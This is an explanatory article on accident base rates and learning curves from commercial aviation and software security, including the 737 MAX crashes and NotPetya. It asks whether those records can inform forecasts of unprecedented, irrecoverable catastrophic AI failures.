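# Accident learning curves and first-of-kind catastrophic AI failures

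## What an accident base rate measures, and the question about AI

An accident base rate is how often accidents occurred in a set of past cases. Engineers, insurers and regulators use base rates to forecast how a machine or activity will perform, assuming that the next case will resemble the earlier ones. Artificial intelligence has a short history, so people who forecast its safety often borrow base rates from older technologies. They usually choose commercial aviation, where deaths per flight fell for decades, or software, where failures continued. People disagree about whether either record is relevant to the worst failures AI might cause, and much of the disagreement is about what a base rate measures.

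### Counting failures

An analyst has to choose which set of past cases to count, called the reference class. Someone who wants the chance that a particular airliner will crash can count crashes among all aircraft, among aircraft of the same make, or among those that one airline flew over the past ten years. The rates will differ, and the analyst can't determine by arithmetic which one is right. The choice is harder for AI because one event can fit several very different classes. When an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code) breaks into a company's network, the event is a software failure, a security breach and an accident with an autonomous machine.

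Some uses of AI have no accident history from which a regulator could derive an acceptable failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by statistical testing, gives emergency response, real-time collision avoidance and urgent medical triage as examples, all work that people used to do largely by instinct. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have an agreed standard of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

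An accident base rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred. Exposure can be measured in flights for airlines, reactor-years for nuclear plants, and queries for a chatbot. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (Higgins) reports more than 89,000 civil aviation accidents and about 185,000 deaths since 1903. Those totals can only grow, however safe flying becomes, but the rate can fall. If the number of flights per year doubles and the number of crashes stays the same, the rate per flight halves. Similarly, AI incidents can become more numerous while the rate per query falls, so the count alone doesn't show whether the rate is rising or falling. Accumulated exposure also measures how much opportunity people have had to learn, an idea Duffey (2007) makes the basis of a theory of accidents.

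### The learning curve

A learning curve is the fall in the failure rate as experience accumulates. Higgins gives a simple example from aviation. In the early decades, pilots sometimes forgot to lower the landing gear and crashed on landing. The industry then fitted warning systems, and this common cause of accidents became uncommon.

The mathematics came from factory costs. In 1936, as Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, recounts, the engineer T. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft dropped by the same fraction with every doubling of cumulative output. Reliability engineers use the same form for failures:

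r(n) = r₁ × n^(−b)

Here r(n) is the probability of failure on the nth use, r₁ is the starting failure rate, and b is the speed of learning. Each doubling of n lowers the failure rate by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b). *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies the same conversion to the cost of magnets and lasers. NIST's engineering handbook, in *Power law (Duane) model*, puts the typical value of b in industrial reliability tests between 0.3 and 0.6, so the failure rate falls by 19 to 34 percent per doubling.

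The formula has two parameters, the initial accident rate and how quickly that rate falls with experience, and we can't infer one from the other. For example, a hypothetical Machine A could have a high accident rate at first that falls quickly, while Machine B has a low initial rate that falls slowly.

| Use | Failure probability of A (r₁ = 0.2, b = 0.5) | Failure probability of B (r₁ = 0.001, b = 0.1) |
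|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100th | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| 10,000th | 1 in 500 | about 1 in 2,500 |

A's failure rate falls a hundredfold over 10,000 uses, while B's falls by about 60 percent. Yet A remains the more dangerous machine until roughly its 566,000th use, and it has about a two in three chance of failing at least once in its first ten uses, against less than 1 in 100 for B. If a single failure were enough to end the enterprise, its survival would depend almost entirely on the early uses, and the steep decline in A's failure rate would come too late to help. That decline might also never happen. In the one case in three where A gets through ten uses without failing, its makers have had no failure to repair, so the assumption that the eleventh use is safer than the first needs some other support.

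The accident rate also does not fall by itself. RAND's *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime* found that aircraft reliability improved with years of service as long as maintenance and product improvement continued. It also found that a hyperbolic formula fit the accident trends more accurately than a learning curve, so the power law is best treated as a convenient approximation.

Novikov explains the curve's shape with a model in which a learner meets situations one after another, and the level of learning is the probability that the next situation is one the learner has already mastered. The curve is exponential if all situations are equally common, and a power law if a few are common and a great many are rare, because the learner masters the common ones early and takes much longer to meet the rare ones. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 uses on average, there is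 still a 90 percent chance that it hasn't come up after 1,000 uses, although the measured failure rate may have fallen a long way by then. The model is pessimistic in one respect, as Novikov acknowledges, because it leaves out generalization, and in practice fixing one fault often helps with similar ones. It still explains how the failure rate can fall steadily while some situations remain as dangerous as they were at the start.

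### From aircraft and software to AI

People who forecast AI's future usually cite the aviation record to support a hopeful view, in which a new technology starts out dangerous, institutions investigate its accidents, and the accident rate falls. The software record supports a less hopeful view, in which complex programs keep failing for as long as people use them, mostly with damage that society can absorb.

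In September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a conference that some accidents are unavoidable with new technology and that the industry should learn from each one (The News International, *Altman says AI accidents are coming*, 2026). He recommended following the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Three weeks later, he said he was willing to accept "bounded risks" in return for the benefits of AI, but not "the really catastrophic risk" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, 2026). His remarks leave open how a system that learns from accidents would deal with a risk whose first accident is unacceptable.

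The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the difficulty early. Existential risks, those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, leave "no opportunity to learn from errors", as Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, put it, so the habit of seeing what happens and then limiting the damage cannot work for them. Applied to the two records, the objection runs as follows:

1. Failures produced the learning curves of aviation and software, because people found the causes and removed them.
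2. Those failures were survivable, and frequent enough to study.
3. A catastrophic AI failure might be neither survivable nor frequent.
4. So the slope of those curves may not apply to it.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about history, and the first is broadly right. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes reliability growth as a cycle of testing, failing, finding the cause and redesigning, with diminishing returns because less probable failures take longer to appear. But people can also learn before a serious failure happens. Higgins notes that since 1997 an American body called the Commercial Aviation Safety Team has searched reports and flight data for precursors, which are lesser events on the causal path to an accident. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) allows that the term can also cover improvements that engineers make on paper before any physical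 test, which is useful for satellites and other systems that are hard to test in operation. Work of that kind lowers r₁ in the formula.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute for aviation, given the number of crashes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that consumer software failures cause inconvenience rather than catastrophe, and objects that AI developers have adopted that industry's habits. The need for frequent failures is clearest in computer security. *Security Mindset*, an essay that draws on two decades of security failures, recalls that programmers took a long time and tried many wrong fixes before they found a proper one for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page. The essay predicts that people trying to align AI with human intentions will not see several real examples of each kind of failure.

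Premise 3 is also a factual claim, but it is about the future, and most of the disagreement is over this premise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a regulator similar to the FAA that could block the release of dangerous models. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls aircraft the best analogy only for the current stage, and expects that the most powerful systems may come to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole. Others doubt that AI developers would ever face a single decisive attempt with no warning beforehand. The premise includes the word "might", so its supporters are committed to a possibility without assigning it a probability.

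If an accident rate fell because people studied failures, its decline is no guide to a failure that people could not study afterwards. Theories of machine learning have a similar gap. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), nearly all of them assume that a learner can recover from any error. The argument about accident rates only removes a reason for confidence and does not estimate the risk. It would be just as sound if catastrophic AI failures had a very low starting rate, like machine B.

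It also leaves room for learning that doesn't come from accidents. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between AI developers in which safety research reduces the danger. The model multiplies the hazard of catastrophe by e^(−S), where S is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of research at the baseline effort adds about 1.03 units of S, which would cut the hazard to about 36 percent of its former level if nothing else changed. An aviation analyst can fit the slope of a learning curve to a century of crashes, but the model's figure for how much danger a month of research removes is an assumption, because there are no catastrophes to check it against.

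### Rare, unprecedented, very large, irrecoverable

The word "catastrophic" tends to run together four properties that can occur separately.

A failure is rare if it seldom happens relative to exposure. Passenger deaths on US airlines are rare (Higgins puts the risk below 1 in 98 million), but many have happened before, the loss is small on the scale of a society, and the industry can investigate and keep operating.

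A failure is unprecedented, or first-of-kind, if it happens in a way that has not produced a failure before. The first airplane accident happened on the Wright brothers' fourth flight, the same day they first flew. One accident in four flights is not rare, and the accident was not large and did not end aviation.

Influenza epidemics have been very large and have happened many times. Bostrom counts them among the disasters that shaped human attitudes to risk because humanity survived them and could adjust.

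A failure is irrecoverable if those affected cannot correct the system and try again. Death in a road accident is irrecoverable for the person who dies, though such deaths are common, familiar and small in scale compared with an epidemic. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

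Whether a failure is recoverable therefore depends on who has to recover. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can endure them. An airliner crash is terminal for the passengers but endurable for the aviation industry. Aviation has a learning curve because the industry survives its crashes and learns from them. In the AI case that worries Bostrom, a badly designed superintelligence destroys humanity, leaving no one to learn from the failure.

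The four properties also cause different problems for a forecaster. Rarity alone means there is too little data, and more exposure provides it. When losses can be very large, a falling number of accidents can hide growing total harm if the remaining accidents are bad enough. An irrecoverable failure provides its first data point too late for anyone to use it. A lack of precedent is sometimes less of an obstacle than it seems. Bostrom gives the example of asteroids. No impact has wiped out humanity, but smaller meteors strike the Earth, and their frequency helps astronomers estimate the chance of a big one. He thought most other existential risks had no such precedent.

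This raises two questions about AI. The first is whether the accident base rate in aviation or software is at all relevant to a failure that would be unprecedented and irrecoverable. The second is how much a trend in ordinary AI harms should change an estimate of the risk of such a failure. That depends on whether today's wrong answers, crashes and break-ins are related to a catastrophe in the way that small meteors are related to a large one.

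## Commercial aviation: falling death risk, and incidents that did not predict it

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has published estimates of the risk of dying on an airline flight since the 1970s. In 2024 he and Jan Reig Torra brought them up to date. They divided passenger deaths worldwide by passenger boardings, so the result is the chance that someone with a boarding pass will die on that flight. Deliberate attacks count as well as accidents. MIT News' *Study* gives the whole series:

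| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times, over a shorter interval |

Flying was about 39 times safer in 2018–2022 than in 1968–1977. Barnett estimates that the risk of death has fallen by about 7 percent a year, which halves it each decade, and the decline hasn't levelled off. A steady percentage fall each year fits the learning-curve formula only if the running total of flights has also grown by a steady percentage each year.

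Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance equipment, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contributed to the decline, but the paper mostly measures the trend and does not establish its cause. The world average also combines very different levels of risk. In the two safer of the study's three groups of countries, the risk in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million per boarding. In the third group it was 36.5 times as high as in the first, so the estimated risk depends heavily on which countries are chosen as the reference class.

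### The figures for 2025

Yearly figures vary much more erratically than figures for whole decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, counted 66 accidents and 72 deaths on scheduled flights in 2023, and 95 accidents and 296 deaths in 2024 (ICAO, 2025). For 2025, ICAO reports 85 accidents and 387 deaths. Deaths rose that year even though fatal accidents fell from ten to four. According to Flight Safety Foundation, 260 of the deaths came from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad in June.

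Unlike ICAO's count, the one from IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, shows a rise in fatal accidents, from seven in 2024 to eight in 2025, out of 51 accidents in 2025. At least part of the gap comes from definitions. ICAO's figures cover scheduled flights, while IATA also includes some charter and repositioning flights and sets a minimum cost of damage. The trend is clearer over longer periods, with IATA's five-year average improving from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

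ICAO's death rate for 2025 comes to about one death per 12.8 million passengers, close to Barnett and Reig Torra's figure for 2018–2022. Both organizations publish a year's results in the following year, so 2025 is the latest year with complete results.

### How a crash makes later flights safer

The learning process in aviation runs roughly as follows.

1. Searchers find the wreckage. An airliner usually comes down in one place, and the broken parts can show which component failed first.
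2. They recover the two flight recorders. One stores instrument readings and control movements, and the other stores the sounds in the cockpit.
3. Investigators work out the causes. Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international aviation, this is the duty of the state where the accident happened.
4. A regulator orders a fix. It can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or modify every aircraft of a type, or to change how crews fly it.
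5. The rest of the fleet keeps flying with the fix in place, and later flights show whether it worked.

The crash of ValuJet Flight 592 near Miami in May 1996 is a typical case. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) quotes the NTSB's conclusions. A maintenance contractor had improperly packed oxygen generators that were then loaded as cargo, and one or more of them started a fire in the hold. The NTSB blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in that class of hold. The crash led the FAA to make both compulsory in 1998 for every American airliner with such a hold.

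IATA found that states completed only 63 percent of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023. The share was 19 percent in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate of any region. But good reports are only one of the things that make flying safe. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, has the highest completion rate, at 81 percent, and the second-highest accident rate.

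### Do ordinary incidents track deaths?

Fatal crashes are now so rare that an airline can go a decade without one through care or luck. More common events, such as damaged landing gear or an engine failure that the crew handled, would be useful warnings if they showed where the next deaths were likely to occur. Barnett and Wang tested this on American airlines.

The Q-statistic is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. This measure of death risk is useful because it doesn't depend on how full an aircraft was when it crashed.

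Q = V / N

N is the number of flights. V is the number of full-loss equivalents, the sum over all flights of the fraction of passengers who died. A safe flight adds 0, a crash that kills everyone adds 1, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. Suppose 10 million flights include four fatal accidents, in which 60 percent of the passengers die on average. V is then 2.4, and Q = V/N is about 1 in 4.2 million. Q does not account for flight length, because most accidents happen near takeoff or landing.

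Barnett and Wang took the major American jet airlines from January 1990 to March 1996 and compared each airline's Q with its rate of nonfatal events per 100,000 departures. If airlines with many incidents were also the deadlier ones, the correlation would be positive, up to a maximum of 1. They found this:

| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with Q |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
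| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Every correlation is negative, so the airlines with more nonfatal events had, if anything, a lower death risk. The correlation was most negative for serious accidents, although these most resemble fatal ones and might be expected to predict deaths best.

Trends over time gave a similar result. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major domestic airlines, while death risk fell by two-thirds. Barnett (2007) adds in *Measure for Measure* that accidents alone more than doubled over those years, while disasters that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight. Across individual years from 1987 to 2006, he found a correlation of −0.18 between accidents per million departures and Q.

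There are several reasons not to read too much into these numbers. An important one is that the established American airlines may have been equally safe. Barnett and Wang found no good evidence that they differed in safety between 1987 and 1996. USAir had the worst record, but chance alone would give some airline a share of the losses that large about 11 percent of the time. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the other established airlines in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If the airlines were equally safe, the differences in Q were luck, and no count of incidents could have predicted them. The correlation across airlines would then be near zero on average, even if incidents were an excellent sign of danger in general.

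The samples are also small. If there were ten airlines, a measured correlation of −0.34 would be compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true value anywhere between about −0.80 and +0.37. Twenty years of annual figures narrow the range only a little, to between −0.58 and +0.29. Both ranges are rough because crash data are too irregular for the standard formula. In Barnett's yearly comparison, Q was so noisy that its correlation with the rate of fatal accidents was only 0.41, even though Q is calculated from those same accidents.

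An airline that records every minor event will look worse than one that doesn't, though it may well be the more careful of the two. A change in reporting habits could also account for part of the doubling in the 1970s and 1980s. Some nonfatal accidents are even evidence of safety. Barnett's example is an Air Canada Boeing 767 that ran out of fuel at cruising altitude in 1983. It counts as an accident, but it also showed the crew's skill, because they landed without engine power on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba and nobody died.

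Over a longer period, the two kinds of event did fall together. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, compared the major airlines' domestic flights in 1955–1977 with those after deregulation in 1978. In the later period, the airlines averaged less than half as many accidents per year, with 40 percent fewer fatal accidents and 28 percent fewer passenger deaths. Whether the two fall together therefore depends on the years chosen. The comparison doesn't refute Barnett's figures for the 1970s and 1980s, because its earlier period starts with propeller aircraft.

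The evidence supports only the modest conclusion that nobody could have used an airline's incident rate in the 1990s to tell whether its passengers were safer than a competitor's. The negative correlations don't show that incidents make passengers safer, and they can't rule out a weak positive link.

A likely reason for the missing link is that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. IATA lists tail strikes, landing-gear trouble, runway excursions and damage on the ground as the most common accidents of 2025. ICAO counted only one accident that year in which a working aircraft flew into terrain, but it caused more than a tenth of all deaths. Better ground handling would reduce the number of accidents without making that kind of crash less likely. Injury rates at industrial plants and a falling number of AI incidents may likewise be poor predictors of a much larger accident.

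### Which near misses airlines learned from

Airlines can learn from incidents even when those incidents do not predict death risk. Barnett and Wang themselves say safety professionals must learn whatever they can from every event. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) investigated whether airlines do.

The study used data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and fixed-effects Poisson regression. Poisson regression suits counts of rare events. The fixed effects compare each airline with its own record at other times, so a lasting difference between airlines, such as a habit of reporting everything, can't produce the result.

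Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and those of other companies, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. According to Georgetown University McDonough School of Business' *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from an event only if it fit a recognized category and people knew that the category had caused accidents before. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* lists faulty cockpit displays, taxiway congestion and false alarms among the near misses in the study.

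Madsen and colleagues think that people tend to treat a near miss as a success because nothing bad happened. Their example is Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, which ran off the end of a short runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000, broke through a metal blast fence and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had come in steeply and too fast. Approaches like this had ended safely before, and each safe landing made them seem more normal.

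Near misses are also hard to interpret. In one month at four American airports, monitoring equipment recorded 40 cases of aircraft on the ground coming within three seconds of a possible collision, but no collisions occurred. Atlanta had the most cases, 21, but it also had by far the most traffic. Per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, Memphis had about 30 cases, Minneapolis nine, Atlanta eight and New York's Kennedy airport five. A high figure might mean that a collision is more likely, or that controllers and pilots there are good at working in tight spaces.

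This ambiguity affects the study as well. If airlines did not improve after the near misses that looked harmless, one explanation is that some really were harmless and there was little to improve. But the pattern is still a concern for anyone hoping to catch a first-of-kind failure early, because its precursors can't belong to a category already known to have caused accidents.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

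The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. It was the twelfth derivative of an airliner first approved in 1967, and it joined an industry with the best safety record in its history. Seventeen months after it entered service, on 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

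The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some extreme conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down. The system relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could activate it in normal flight. On both fatal flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Boeing had removed references to MCAS from the pilots' documentation.

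No one could have predicted this from the accident statistics. Earlier 737s did not have MCAS, so their fifty years of flights provided no information about it, and the MAX's own early flights provided very little. By the time regulators grounded the MAX, it had suffered about two catastrophic accidents per million flights, according to unofficial industry estimates in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. That was about seven times the worldwide rate of fatal airline accidents in 2012–2016, though it would be a very low rate for a new rocket.

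If the true rate was two disasters per million flights, the aircraft would still have had a 61 percent chance of completing its first 250,000 flights without one. An airliner with the ordinary rate would have had a 93 percent chance. Completing 250,000 flights without a disaster is therefore only about one and a half times as likely with the safer aircraft, so it would have been weak evidence of safety.

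The design did contain a warning, because anyone who knew that MCAS could act repeatedly on one bad reading, and that pilots hadn't heard of it, had good reason to worry before the first flight. The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but later handed final approval back to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Several FAA engineers did not fully understand the system until January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which the House committee took as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

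#### Why the first crash did not prevent the second

The learning process began quickly once the Lion Air crash had exposed the fault. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive. It told crews to use existing procedures but left the software unchanged (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report on 27 November, but it contained no analysis, and they had not yet found the cockpit voice recorder. Their final report came out in October 2019, a year after the crash and seven months after the next one.

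The Lion Air crash also followed a near miss. The day before, a different crew had the same trouble in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. The aircraft then went back into service.

Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that an FAA risk analysis finished on 3 December forecast 15.4 more fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody corrected the fault, based on an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer, and asked why the FAA hadn't grounded the MAX at once. Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* gives an FAA representative's reply that the agency had recognized the unsafe condition from the start and that such analyses often overstate the danger. Boeing had agreed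 to tell crews how to respond and was working on new software. The target date for the software was 12 April 2019, 33 days after the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

The FAA's forecast of 15 accidents over 45 years implied that another crash soon was unlikely. If the accidents were spread evenly, there would be one every three years, which gives about a 12 percent chance of one in the 132 days between the two crashes. The chance should have been much lower because only a few hundred of the 4,800 aircraft were flying. The second crash was therefore either very bad luck or a sign that the forecast was too optimistic.

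There is good reason to doubt the forecast. The FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The House committee listed faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond among the causes of both crashes. The decision to keep flying thus depended on the kind of judgment that the Lion Air crash had already called into question. Investigators had identified the system involved before they understood how pilots would behave when it failed, and the interim fix relied on the pilots.

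#### Why the industry could recover

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the Ethiopian crash. In the United States it stayed grounded until November 2020, while Boeing changed the software and several bodies examined the certification process. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists the reviews, including an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general and a special committee's review, whose recommendations the FAA answered with a plan in May 2020.

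This was possible because each failure stayed within one aircraft. Passengers could travel on other aircraft, and a grounded MAX posed no danger while engineers worked on it. Investigators would not have those 20 months if a failure spread beyond the machine where it began or resisted attempts to shut it down.

The two crashes hardly show in the long-run record. Both happened in 2018–2022, which still has the lowest death risk of any period in Barnett and Reig Torra's series.

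## Software and cybersecurity: frequent failures and a few very large ones

Software has no equivalent of Barnett's death risk per boarding. The figure people quote most often is the number of vulnerabilities published each year. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or disable it. Most publicly known ones get a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Adding up the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* gives these totals:

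| Period | Published CVEs | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 | |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| January–November 2026 | 106,057 | +150% |

Other counts for 2025, the latest full year, are slightly higher. The technology site The Stack gives 48,185.

Forecasters underestimated the jump in CVEs in 2026. In February, FIRST, an international association of security teams, predicted 43,757 for the whole year. By May the forecast had risen to 65,632 (Gamblin 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*). The actual total passed the February figure in July and the May figure in September. Forecasters had tens of thousands of cases a year to work from, but the total still exceeded the February forecast by more than half, mainly because people changed how they look for flaws and report them.

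### Why the count does not measure harm

A CVE is a software flaw that somebody noticed, and unlike a plane crash, it may never have caused a failure. The number of CVEs, like an airline's incident count, depends partly on how hard people look and how much they report.

In 2026 people searched much harder for vulnerabilities. Epoch AI notes that the rise in reports coincided with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic said in May that the model had already helped identify more than 10,000 serious bugs, not all of them public. Gamblin attributes nearly all of the excess in the first four months to two organizations that greatly increased their reporting, and doesn't think software suddenly became less secure.

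Reporting rules also affect CVE counts. The Linux kernel team began issuing its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and assigns them to ordinary bug fixes, reasoning that any bug might affect security. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) describes researchers who "farm" CVEs by finding one flaw in several near-identical copies of a hobby program and requesting a number for each. VulnDB, a commercial database that covers every CVE and many other flaws, listed only 44,146 vulnerabilities in 2025.

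Analysts also don't agree on how to measure exposure. They could divide the number of published flaws by lines of code, installed copies or hours of use. But nobody knows how much code the world runs, so published flaws per line may have fallen while the total rose.

Many of the additional flaws are rated as serious. The share rated high or critical rose from 41 percent in 2025 to 50 percent in the first eleven months of 2026. But a rating describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, and few flaws are ever exploited. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of real attacks for 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4 percent of those published, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. Because the number of published flaws rose by almost half, the number exploited still rose by perhaps 10 to 15 percent. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's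 researchers, who use a narrower count, found a steeper rise, with 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 against 127 in all of 2025.

### Finding, patching and restoring

Software remains usable despite these flaws because people can usually repair it quickly and cheaply. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the maker has a limited time, often 90 days, to write a patch before the finder publishes the details. The maker then sends the patch over the internet to every machine that accepts updates. If attackers have already broken in, the victim wipes the affected machines, reinstalls clean software and restores its data from a backup.

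A company that has one computer failure a month, each lasting a day, loses about 3 percent of its time. It can operate this way indefinitely, and may find it cheaper to restore systems faster than to prevent every failure. But if one in a thousand of these failures were beyond repair and ended the company, it would have about an 11 percent chance of closing within ten years. Until then, its failure record would look the same as that of a company without this risk.

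The loop also works less well in practice than in theory. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and some owners take a very long time to install it. Estonian cybersecurity agency RIA's *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities* reports that attackers were still using flaws known for years, and that some kept their access to a system even after its owner patched it. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. AI may be adding to the backlog of unpatched flaws, since VulnCheck describes a growing gap between the flaws that AI tools find and the patches for them.

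Fixing individual flaws hasn't eliminated whole types of flaw either. Programmers eventually found a proper fix for cross-site scripting, the web-page attack that *Security Mindset* used as an example of slow learning. Yet The Stack reports more than 8,000 such flaws in 2025, about one in six CVEs. The FAA could order every American airline to fit smoke detectors in its cargo holds after the ValuJet crash, but no one can give a similar order to everyone who writes web pages, so programmers keep repeating old mistakes in new code.

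### How the sizes of losses are distributed

Counts treat a stolen laptop and a breach of a billion accounts as one event each. To describe sizes, statisticians often fit a power law:

P(loss ≥ V) ∝ 1 / V^b

The exponent b determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and a smaller b means a heavier tail. Raising the loss threshold tenfold makes losses above it about a fifth as common if b is 0.7, and nearly half as common if b is 0.35.

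*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated the exponent b at 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal records lost in a breach. The exponent stayed the same while total losses grew sharply, and it was similar across organizations of different types and sizes.

A later study found that it had changed for hacking by outsiders. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) examined 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records between 2005 and 2017. The yearly number of breaches above 50,000 records was stable, but hacks made up a growing share of them, and hacks of more than a million records increased by about 19 percent a year. For hacks, b fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. The expected number of records stolen by hackers in six months rose roughly tenfold in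 about five years, an increase that the total number of large breaches did not show.

The finding is open to dispute, because Edwards and colleagues concluded in 2016 that breaches were not becoming heavier-tailed. The tail also has a limit, because a breach can't expose more records than the largest database holds. Two studies that Wheatley and colleagues cite imply that a breach of ten times as many records costs only two to six times as much.

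Estimates of financial losses, by contrast, show a decline. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber events since 1998 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion, 82 percent of it from events between 1998 and 2004. The decline may be real, but the data are poor. Two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, account for about 40 percent of the total, and Johansmeyer chose the loss figures for both largely because they matched estimates from Mi2g, a firm that other experts accused of exaggerating cyber risks.

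Insurers are most interested in losses larger than any so far. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that affected several organizations at once. They measured size by the number of victims and found that events ten times as large were about 5.5 times rarer, which is close to Maillart and Sornette's result for data breaches. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion, would happen about once in 206 years.

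That figure is very uncertain. Refitting the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data gave estimates with a standard deviation of 621 years. Two other curves that make giant events much rarer fit the data about equally well. The power law also predicts an event ten times the size of the largest only once in 28 years, but Henderson and colleagues count nine that big in Johansmeyer's list over the past 28 years. They reply that most of the losses on the list are from before 2005. If so, the base rate depends heavily on which years an analyst includes, as it did in the aviation comparisons.

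### NotPetya

NotPetya, a piece of malicious software, began spreading in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, had broken into the maker of a popular Ukrainian tax program and used its update system to infect customers. NotPetya then copied itself across company networks. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, but it also collected passwords from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the files because the damage was permanent.

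NotPetya reached at least 65 countries. Published estimates of the loss run from $3 billion to $57 billion, and Johansmeyer uses the White House's figure of $10 billion, or $13 billion in 2025 dollars. That loss is slightly below the average for the 24 events on Johansmeyer's list, although the American government called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

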